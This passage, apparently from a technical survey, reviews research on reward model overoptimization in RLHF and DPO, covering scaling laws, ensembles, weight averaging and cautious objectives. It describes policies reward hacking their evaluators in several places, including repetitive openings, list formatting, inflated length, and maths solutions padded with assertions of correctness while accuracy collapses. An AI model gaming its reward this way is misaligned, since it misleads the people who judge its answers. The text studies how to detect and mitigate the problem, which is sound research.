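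### A reward model as the source of truth

The gold reward model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. A GPT-3 policy fine-tuned on human-written answers generated pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts. The gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of the labels for testing and used the other 90,000 to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

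The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-$n$ or PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. They measured gold reward in standard deviations, with zero set at the policy's average before optimization.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the gold score for this one later rose again, but the curves are smooth when averaged over many prompts.

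### Two formulas for the curve

Let $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ be the distance between the optimized policy and the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas describe the gold reward $R$ well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and on the optimization method. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of distance, and $\beta$ is how fast that gain shrinks. This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes on the data, not by deriving them from a theory. They suspect that $\beta$ mostly reflects extremal Goodhart.

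Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula when they had only seen results up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results accurately.

The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues explain in their conference paper that they chose its shape after seeing all the data, then fitted the coefficients to the early part of each curve and checked them against the rest. The formula also has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, which can't be right. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ fixes the slope, but that version extrapolated substantially worse.

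### Where the peak lies

Each peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-$n$ the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak and its height are

$$d^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which gives

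$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \beta d^{*}$$

Take an invented case of best-of-$n$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The peak is at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. Suppose a better reward model halves $\beta$ and leaves $\alpha$ alone:

| KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed | Gold reward, $\beta = 0.25$ | Gold reward, $\beta = 0.125$ |
|---|---|---|---|
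| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Halving $\beta$ doubles the height of the peak but moves it to 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples per prompt, more than anyone would draw. Most of the benefit comes much sooner. With the same 150 samples, the better reward model already gives 1.50 instead of 1.00, and the last doubling of the number of samples before the peak adds almost nothing. For best-of-$n$ with a good reward model, the compute needed for sampling is therefore likely to stop a developer before overoptimization does.

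Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The predicted peak is extremely sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves it from about 7 to 20 nats. Reducing it to 0.25 would give a peak of 5.0 at about 400 nats. An error of a few hundredths in $\beta$ could make the prediction badly wrong, so it would be unwise to plan a long training run around it.

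In both formulas, any positive $\beta$ produces a peak. Removing it would require $\beta$ to reach zero.

### What moved the peak

Larger proxies raised the peak when the policy and the 90,000 comparisons were held fixed. Both best-of-$n$ coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted all the proxies, and only $\beta$ changed, falling as the proxies grew.

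If $\beta$ kept falling by a fixed amount each time the proxy became ten times larger, it would reach zero at some finite size and the peak would disappear. This experiment can't show whether that would happen with human raters. A proxy that copied the gold model perfectly would have no peak, because proxy and gold reward would be identical. The largest proxy was already half the size of the gold model and had the same architecture, so some of the fall in $\beta$ may come from the proxy becoming more like that particular gold model.

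More comparisons also helped, although the coefficients varied less regularly than they did with size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693 on new pairs. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced this only to 0.686, and four passes through the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and much better gold scores after optimization. So the small datasets contained too little information, and more training steps couldn't make up for it. These results left the relationship unclear, but in Aouad and colleagues' later law, the peak grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

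Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, although the researchers had expected it to exploit the proxy sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The comparison used a proxy of 12 million parameters, and a repeat with 3 billion gave similar results. If this holds more widely, a stronger assistant will peak at about the same KL divergence as a weaker one but gain less from the same reward model.

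The KL penalty did not measurably raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving away from its starting point earlier, so its effect on gold reward was the same as ending the training run early. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues, who used no penalty in their other reinforcement learning runs, warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

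They also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. Some changes to a policy increase its KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. A KL limit in nats that is safe for one method may therefore be unsafe for another.

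### The same curve in direct preference optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested whether overoptimization also occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. It used Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 92,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The gold reward was the share of 256 new posts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

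The experiment covered DPO and two variants, SLiC and IPO. All three train on the margin by which the policy has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but more and more slowly. SLiC's loss stops falling once the margin reaches a set value, and IPO's rises as the margin moves away from that value in either direction. The experiment ran each method at seven strengths of the KL penalty.

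In all three methods, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after a quarter of the data, about 23,000 comparisons, and got worse as they trained on the rest. This is compatible with the finding that more comparisons help a reward model, because in DPO each new batch of comparisons also pushes the policy further from the reference policy, so the amount of data and the amount of optimization increase together.

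The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference policy and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models overoptimize less. A DPO policy is also its own implicit reward model, so making it larger improves the reward model as well. This explains the apparent conflict with their finding on policy size.

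Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well as Gao's reinforcement learning formula. So the rise and fall in win rates seems robust, though no single formula clearly fits best. A smaller check with Google's Gemma2-2b on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers showed the same rise and fall for DPO and SLiC.

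One possible cause is that a policy can minimize the DPO loss while putting most of its probability on answers outside the data. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the reference policy gives equal probability, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so a policy that gives each of them 50% minimizes it, and so does one that gives them 1% each and gives 98% to C, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the loss has many such solutions. In a small artificial test with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

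Correcting for length, one known exploit, did not help much. When the same researchers added this correction in training the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the curve changed, but the win rate still fell after its peak, and the correction may even have made the decline worse. The policy was evidently exploiting something besides length.

### Repeating the experiment with larger models

The gold model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* was small by today's standards. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters. It came from a different model family (Llama) than the proxies (Qwen3), so the gold model and the proxies are less likely to make the same mistakes. However, the study did not train a policy.

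Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, did train policies, using AI judges as reward models. Each judge read two stories and wrote which was better. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more votes counted as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. It then labelled about 21,800 pairs to train proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

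The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and learned through online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the proxy judge picked one, and the DPO loss moved the policy towards it. Raychev and colleagues rated the policies every 10 steps with Elo scores, which turn wins and losses into a single rating, as in chess.

Larger judges again raised the peak gold rating. With judges that gave their verdict directly, a policy with 4 billion parameters peaked at 1,488 under a 4-billion judge, 1,549 under an 8-billion judge and 1,719 under a 14-billion judge. So using a judge larger than the policy could help. The pattern was less regular for judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, where the 8-billion judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one (1,507 against 1,451).

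These are only the highest ratings within about 460 steps, and all five runs reached them at step 420 or later. Training ended too soon to show how much further the runs could have improved or whether they would have declined. In another comparison, which used its own rating scale, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained by a reasoning judge of the same size did decline, from a peak of 803 to 501 by step 460. A policy trained by the same judge model without any judge training was at 542 by that step. Judge training had made the model a better judge to learn from at first, but that advantage was gone by the end of the run.

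The results for policy size look different from those of Gao and colleagues. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion policy around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130. The largest policy also had the highest peak. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. But they measured the peaks in training steps, while Gao and colleagues used KL divergence, and the surviving KL records are too incomplete to convert one into the other. The larger policy may just have moved away from its starting point in fewer steps. The two experiments therefore don't settle whether more capable policies overoptimize sooner.

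A developer can't tell from held-out accuracy alone which reward model will allow the most improvement. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, but that looks doubtful as a general rule. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on held-out stories at every size, yet direct judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. In five of the eight, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. In another test, training against a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training against a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. The DPO experiments had also shown no relationship, within any one model size, between how well the implicit reward predicted preferences and the quality of the policy's summaries.

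### What a gold model misses

Replacing people with a gold model removes rater error from the experiment, because whatever the gold model prefers counts as better by definition. Any decline in gold reward must therefore come from reward-model error, so Gao and colleagues showed that this error alone is enough to make gold reward peak and then fall. But their curves don't show what happens when raters choose answers that only appear good, which they call the main limitation of their work.

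The proxy and gold model may also share errors. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for both, so the two could well overrate some of the same answers. When optimization finds such an answer, the experiment records an improvement. For this reason, Gao and colleagues say in the conference version that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The benefit of larger proxies may therefore be smaller than it appears from the curves.

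The riddle shows that a gold model can be wrong. The best of 30,000 answers described a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55 and the correct answer, "A sponge", 0.48, so on this prompt a change from the right answer to a wrong one counted as an improvement.

Raychev and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a much larger gold judge. For one of their highest-rated policies, 94% of the stories began with the same line. A judge that sees two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition, but someone using the assistant every day would soon notice it. They also had a different judge, with 235 billion parameters, compare stories from policies trained by direct and reasoning judges. It preferred the direct judges' policies in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 63%). This does not confirm the clear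 advantage those policies had under the gold judge, which itself gave direct verdicts.

Human judges have also found the rise and fall, so the doubt is about how high the peak is, how far away it is, and how much a larger reward model moves it. Gao and colleagues also caution against extrapolating their formulas to more capable systems, because the policies they tested were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and the formulas may not hold for policies that can.

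## Experiments with ensembles and cautious rewards

Gao and colleagues raised the peak by using larger reward models, but these are expensive because each must start from a larger pretrained model. A cheaper option is to train an ensemble, which is several reward models of the same size whose scores are combined. Developers can also change the training objective so that the policy gets a lower reward for answers unlike those that raters compared. Both approaches are meant to reduce the effect of errors in the reward model, but they don't address mistakes by the raters.

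### Why several reward models might help

Suppose each of $k$ reward models makes errors with variance $v$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The error in their average score then has variance

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging five reward models cuts the error variance from $v$ to $0.2v$ if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to $0.6v$, and adding more models can't bring it below $0.5v$. Some correlation is likely, since the models usually learn from the same comparisons and often start from the same pretrained model.

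The reward models in an ensemble should give similar scores to answers like those in the training data. They may extrapolate differently on unfamiliar answers, so a wide spread of scores is a warning that the scores may be unreliable. The usual ways to combine the scores are the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of either the standard deviation $s$ or the variance $s^2$.

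The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the overall level of a model's scores, so the ensemble's minimum score might always come from whichever model scores lowest overall. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small penalty in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Here is how the rules treat four invented answers:

| Answer | True quality | Scores from five models | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean $- s$ | Mean $- 0.5s^2$ |
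|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and ordinary | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Bad, one model errs | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 3.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.28 |
| Bad, all five err | 0.4 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.2, 1.1, 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Excellent but unusual | 1.2 | 0.7, 1.7, 1.2, 0.9, 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.13 |

When one model overrates the bad answer by 3 points, the mean ranks it above the good one, but every other rule rejects it. The mean would still have ranked the good answer first with an error of up to 2.5 points, five times the gap in quality. When all five models make the same mistake, every rule chooses the bad answer, because there is no disagreement to penalize. The last row shows a drawback of caution, since the minimum and the mean minus $s$ both rank the ordinary answer above the best one.

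### Large gains with synthetic labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and ensembles of five proxy reward models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. The proxies in each ensemble learned from the same data and differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

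Coste and colleagues ran best-of-$n$ sampling against ensembles of reward models, with $n$ up to 12,500, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than the average single model's on clean labels and about 75% higher on noisy ones. The researchers saw no decline in gold reward when they scored responses by the ensemble's minimum or by its mean minus half the variance, but the plain mean did lead to a decline on noisy labels.

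These percentages compare gold rewards at the end of the run, when the single models trained on noisy labels had already passed their peak, so they reflect both a higher peak and a smaller decline. The clean-label result is weak evidence that ensembles remove the peak, because overoptimization was hard to observe in that range even with single models. The researchers used noisy labels for that reason.

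PPO is a harder test because it can move the policy much further from its starting point. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. With a small penalty of 0.01, they prevented it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent overoptimization, and the resulting policy was substantially worse. Combining a cautious rule with a KL penalty therefore works better than using either alone.

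Coste and colleagues then extended the run with the small KL penalty from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. Gold reward stayed near its best level, and they concluded that ensembles remove the need to stop early. That seems too strong, because under a KL penalty there is a point where diverging further would add more penalty than reward, and a policy that has reached it can train for thousands more steps without being optimized any harder. Gold reward did decline when the same ensembles were used without the penalty. The experiment therefore supports the claim that ensembles raise the peak and soften the decline, and that adding a small penalty is a practical way to stop near the peak.

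In one pair of sample answers, the ensemble stopped the repetition but did not make the answer correct. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub for a variety of airlines. The policy trained with the variance penalty wrote a more varied answer, but it placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

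### Human labels and different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

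Two of the three tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries and the other of assistant replies. In the third, the reward models learned from labelled examples to judge whether a summary was factually consistent with its source news article.

The 25 models performed almost identically on held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant replies. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

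Reward models that shared their pretraining agreed more, which was a disadvantage. The answers that one of them ranked highest also got high scores from the others, but much lower scores from models with different pretraining. This is probably because fine-tuning starts from the features a model learned in pretraining, so models with the same pretraining tend to extrapolate from the same features. The gap did not disappear in larger models. Coste and colleagues' ensembles consisted entirely of models with the same pretraining.

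One experiment used the largest reward models tested to pick the best of $n$ Reddit summaries, and an even larger T5 reward model to compare each pick with a summary from the reference policy. The pick was rated higher 85.3% of the time for the average single model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% for an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. The rule for combining scores mattered less than the diversity of the members. Taking the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the other rules, although cautious rules did slightly better with small reward models on summaries.

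With reinforcement learning, the T5 judge's scores fell under strong optimization for many single models and sibling ensembles. For ensembles whose members had different pretraining, they fell only at the smallest model size. The evidence that larger diverse ensembles remove the peak depends on this judge, which was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles and probably shares some of their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen that data, as the judge, they found more reward hacking, with win rates falling as KL divergence grew. Diverse ensembles still did better than single models under PaLM 2, which is fairly good evidence that they raise the peak.

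### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific changes in the policies' answers and found five that even the diverse ensembles did not prevent:

- Assistant replies increasingly took the form of lists. The share rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest sequence of characters that a Reddit summary shared with the original post also doubled.
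- News summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
- These news summaries also left out more of the numbers, which makes a factual mistake less likely but the summary less useful.

The lists are the most informative case. They made up about 8% of both the replies raters preferred and the replies they rejected, so raters showed no overall preference for lists that the reward models could have learned. This looks like an error shared by several separately pretrained reward models. Summary length is more ambiguous because raters did prefer slightly longer summaries, and optimization turned that preference into a large change in length.

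Disagreement fails as a warning when the models extrapolate in the same direction. In the earlier example, a reward model had seen only answers of 50 to 300 words, where longer was better. Suppose five such models learn slopes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points per 100 words. At 300 words, their mean score is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.4. At 2,000 words, the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 2.8. The models disagree more about the long answer, but after one standard deviation is subtracted, it still scores 17.2 and the short answer scores 2.6.

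Subtracting a multiple of the variance works better, because variance grows with the square of the length. But with the weight of 0.5 that Coste and colleagues used, answers of 5,000 words get the highest reward. Lowering this to 300 words would take a weight of about 8, and comparisons between short answers would give a developer no reason to choose that weight.

### Evaluators from different model families

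If different random seeds provide too little diversity, models from different developers might provide more. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* on grade-school maths problems, where they could check the answers mechanically. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote a solution. An evaluator, a general language model with no training on preference judgements, then read the solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes".

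When the policy evaluated itself, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with a reward based on the known answers. But when training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy filled its solutions with claims that the conclusion was the only logical one, or repeated the final answer many times.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had learned templates that most of the evaluators scored highly.

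Accuracy collapsed even though averaging logarithms is a fairly cautious rule. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had put it at 31%. Because one very low probability reduces the reward so much, the collapse probably reflects weaknesses the evaluators shared. The researchers measured accuracy against known answers, so the decline can't be an artefact of a faulty gold model. Preference reward models might behave differently, and maths problems are a narrow test, but this is strong evidence that combining varied models doesn't by itself remove the peak.

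Giving the evaluator the correct answer for some problems worked much better. With correct answers for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it fell only slightly. Correct answers add information about which solutions are right, while another evaluator working from the same solution does not. However, this method only works for questions that have a known answer.

### Merging reward models into one

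An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation to score an answer as a single model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by putting three separate scoring layers on top of one reward model. In PPO runs, this design reached about the same gold reward as three full models, while with an ordinary single model the gold reward rose and then fell, as usual. But the three layers share everything beneath them, so the design saves computation without adding the diversity that helped Eisenstein and colleagues.

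In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) average the weights of several reward models instead of their scores, which produces one model of ordinary size. The models differ in their data order, learning rate and other settings, and in the checkpoint from which their training starts. Averaging works because the models all derive from the same pretrained network, and fine-tuning leaves them close enough that averaging the weights of two gives a network at least as accurate as the two are on average.

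A simplified model suggests how weight averaging could help. Suppose each training run has probability $p$ of learning a feature of an answer, and the feature affects the score only if the run learns it. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature an influence proportional to $p$. Averaging the network weights makes it proportional to $p^2$, because two successive layers must both carry the feature. A quirk that one run in five learns then has an influence of 0.04 instead of 0.2, while a feature that nine runs in ten learn has 0.81 instead of 0.9. If every run learns to favour length, though, the influence of length is 1 under either method. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that their method would probably reproduce a bias shared by all the runs.

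"WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" tested weight averaging on Reddit summaries, with a large language model supplying the preference labels. The same model later judged the policies, so the experiment leaves out rater error. A policy trained on the weight average of six reward models beat one trained on the best single model 79.4% of the time, but gold reward still eventually collapsed. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse compared with six but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the four extra models were individually less accurate. Weight averaging therefore raised the peak, up to a point, and delayed the decline. It also beat ordinary score averaging, but this was tested only against two-member ensembles because larger ones took too much computation to run.

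In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) build the diversity of an ensemble into one network. They copy certain layers of a language model into eight "experts". One is always active, and a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training the model on human comparisons, they merge the experts into an ordinary reward model, giving the always-active expert a weight of 75%. Scoring then takes about as long as with a single model, while an ensemble of four takes four times as long.

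In PPO runs with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, gold reward under an ordinary reward model rose early and then collapsed. Under the merged model, it peaked higher and also declined, but finished well above the ordinary one. The version with six routed experts also generally produced higher gold reward than weight averaging and ensembles of four that used the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. When Fu and Xue left the six experts unmerged, gold reward reached a lower peak than with the merged model but generally kept rising until training stopped at 3,000 steps.

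The gold model was trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, so these curves may understate the decline. The differences were smaller with GPT-4.1 nano as a separate judge. Policies trained with the six-expert merged model won 22.0% of comparisons against those trained with the mean ensemble and lost 17.6%, with the rest tied. Against the reference policy, which had no preference training, they won 36.4% and lost 29.3%, a modest gain. Fu and Xue have tested only small models.

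### Stronger penalties for leaving the data

DPO has no separate reward model to ensemble, but it can still use a more cautious objective. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization, and they add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. Let $z = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. The chi-squared divergence is the average of $(z-1)^2$ over the reference policy's answers, which equals the average of $z$ over the trained policy's answers, minus one.

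If the comparisons come from the reference policy, $z$ measures how much the trained policy relies on an answer relative to how much data there is about it. An answer that has become 100 times as likely counts as 100 in this average, but only as $\log 100$, or 4.6, in the KL divergence.

Chi-squared preference optimization changes one line of DPO's code, replacing $\log z$ in the loss with $z + \log z$ and limiting how large the difference between two answers can get. Suppose an answer's reward is $10\lambda$ above that of an answer whose probability stays the same. The optimal policy makes the better-scoring answer about 22,000 times as likely under the KL penalty, but only 8.8 times as likely under the combined penalty.

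In the three-answer example from the first section, this method raises the highest attainable quality from 0.862 to 0.872, because the policy can drop B almost completely before C gains much. At $\lambda = 0.005$, quality is 0.85 instead of 0.555. Most of that second difference comes from the stronger penalty holding the policy back, since at the same proxy reward, 0.622, quality is about 0.85 with either method. The method makes it harder to overshoot the peak by accident, but quality still falls past the peak, and as $\lambda$ goes to zero the policy still ends up giving answer C every time.

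Huang and colleagues prove that a policy trained with their method does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well, a guarantee that ordinary DPO lacks. The number of comparisons needed depends on how well the data cover that one policy. Without the method's caution, the data would have to cover every policy that training might reach, because training could go wrong by favoring a single overrated answer.

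The guarantee assumes that the comparisons are between answers from the reference policy. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) note that developers often use comparisons collected from other models, and prove that the method can then fail. In their example, many comparisons involve the best of three answers but very few involve a bad one. If the bad answer's true reward is one point lower, a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model will still prefer it 27% of the time, and a single such judgement can mislead training. For a dataset of any size, they construct a case in which DPO has at least a 10% chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same is true of the chi-squared method if its penalty is weak enough.

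Their alternative, POWER-DL, relies on how well the comparisons cover an answer instead of how likely the initial model was to give it. It also adjusts the labels during training so that untrustworthy pairs have less and less influence. It beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks judged by a language model. It also maintained or improved performance on maths problems, where DPO sometimes caused a large drop. These results compare finished models, so they show that the method got more out of the same data, but not what would happen to quality if optimization continued.

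Both guarantees assume that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, so they allow for random mistakes but not for a shared bias. The trained policy is also guaranteed only to come close to the best policy that the comparisons cover. If an assistant could give better answers than any in the data, training would not reward those answers until someone collected comparisons that included them.

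## Experiments with larger reward models, more data and fresh feedback

Ensembles and cautious training objectives are meant to get more out of the comparisons a developer already has. A developer with a bigger budget can also train a larger reward model, gather more data, or keep collecting comparisons as the assistant changes. All three have helped in some experiments, but the gains from larger reward models and more data shrank quickly, and a more accurate reward model often didn't produce a better assistant.

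### Larger reward models

The largest proxy that Gao and colleagues tested had 3 billion parameters. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues trained more than 20 models from the GLM family, with 9 billion, 32 billion and about 200 billion parameters, and scored the policies on benchmarks instead of with a gold model. Their reward models learned from both preference judgements on chat answers and correctness labels on answers to maths and coding problems, so they partly predict whether an answer is correct.

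In the main comparison, a policy with 9 billion parameters learned by PPO from a reward model of 9 or 32 billion. It wrote several answers to each prompt and learned from all of them. Before this training, its average score on five benchmarks of maths, science, coding and general knowledge was 50.7. Afterwards it was:

| Answers per prompt | 9-billion reward model | 32-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|
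| 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

The larger reward model added 1.2 points with four answers per prompt and 0.6 with 16. Increasing the number of answers from four to 16 added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and only 0.1 with the larger one.

Nearly all of this improvement came on questions with a known answer. The smaller reward model produced the better policy on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality from which the researchers had removed the maths and reasoning questions. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model fitted noise in the preference judgements. AlignBench is only one of the six benchmarks, but it comes closest to measuring what preference training is meant to improve.

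The reward models helped more when used to select answers than when used to train policies. On four reasoning benchmarks, best-of-$n$ scores rose much more with $n$ than PPO scores did with the number of answers per prompt. The comparison somewhat favors best-of-$n$, which gets $n$ attempts at each test question while the trained policy gets one. Even so, a developer who judged these reward models by best-of-$n$ would have overestimated the gains from training.

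As training continued over more than 200,000 prompts, the reward rose steadily, but scores on most reasoning benchmarks improved quickly at first and then barely moved. This was a plateau rather than the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, but the later increases in reward brought almost no improvement in the answers.

Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. The pattern was similar with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so the policy being larger than its reward model can't be the whole explanation. Hou and colleagues call this inverse scaling, but that may be too pessimistic, since a stronger policy has fewer mistakes left to correct. For example, if the small policy had started with 40% of the questions right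 and the large one with 70%, gains of 4.4 and 1.9 points would have removed about 7% and 6% of their errors.

### Reward models that reason before they score

An ordinary reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. A generative reward model writes an assessment before scoring, and the assessment can vary between attempts, so a developer can get more accurate scores by sampling more assessments. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, used this idea to build DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter reward model.

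DeepSeek-GRM reads a prompt and one or more answers. It writes principles for judging the answers, critiques the answers using those principles, and scores each one from 1 to 10. It was first trained to imitate assessments that had identified the best answer. Reinforcement learning then gave it a reward of +1 when its highest score went to the answer marked best in the preference data, and −1 otherwise.

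Good principles can make a model's judgments much more accurate. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, Gemma-2-27B chose the better answer 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself and 68.0% with a filtered set written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with its own and 77.8% with the filtered set. However, the researchers kept only principles that led to the correct verdict, so the filtered sets may have revealed some of the answers.

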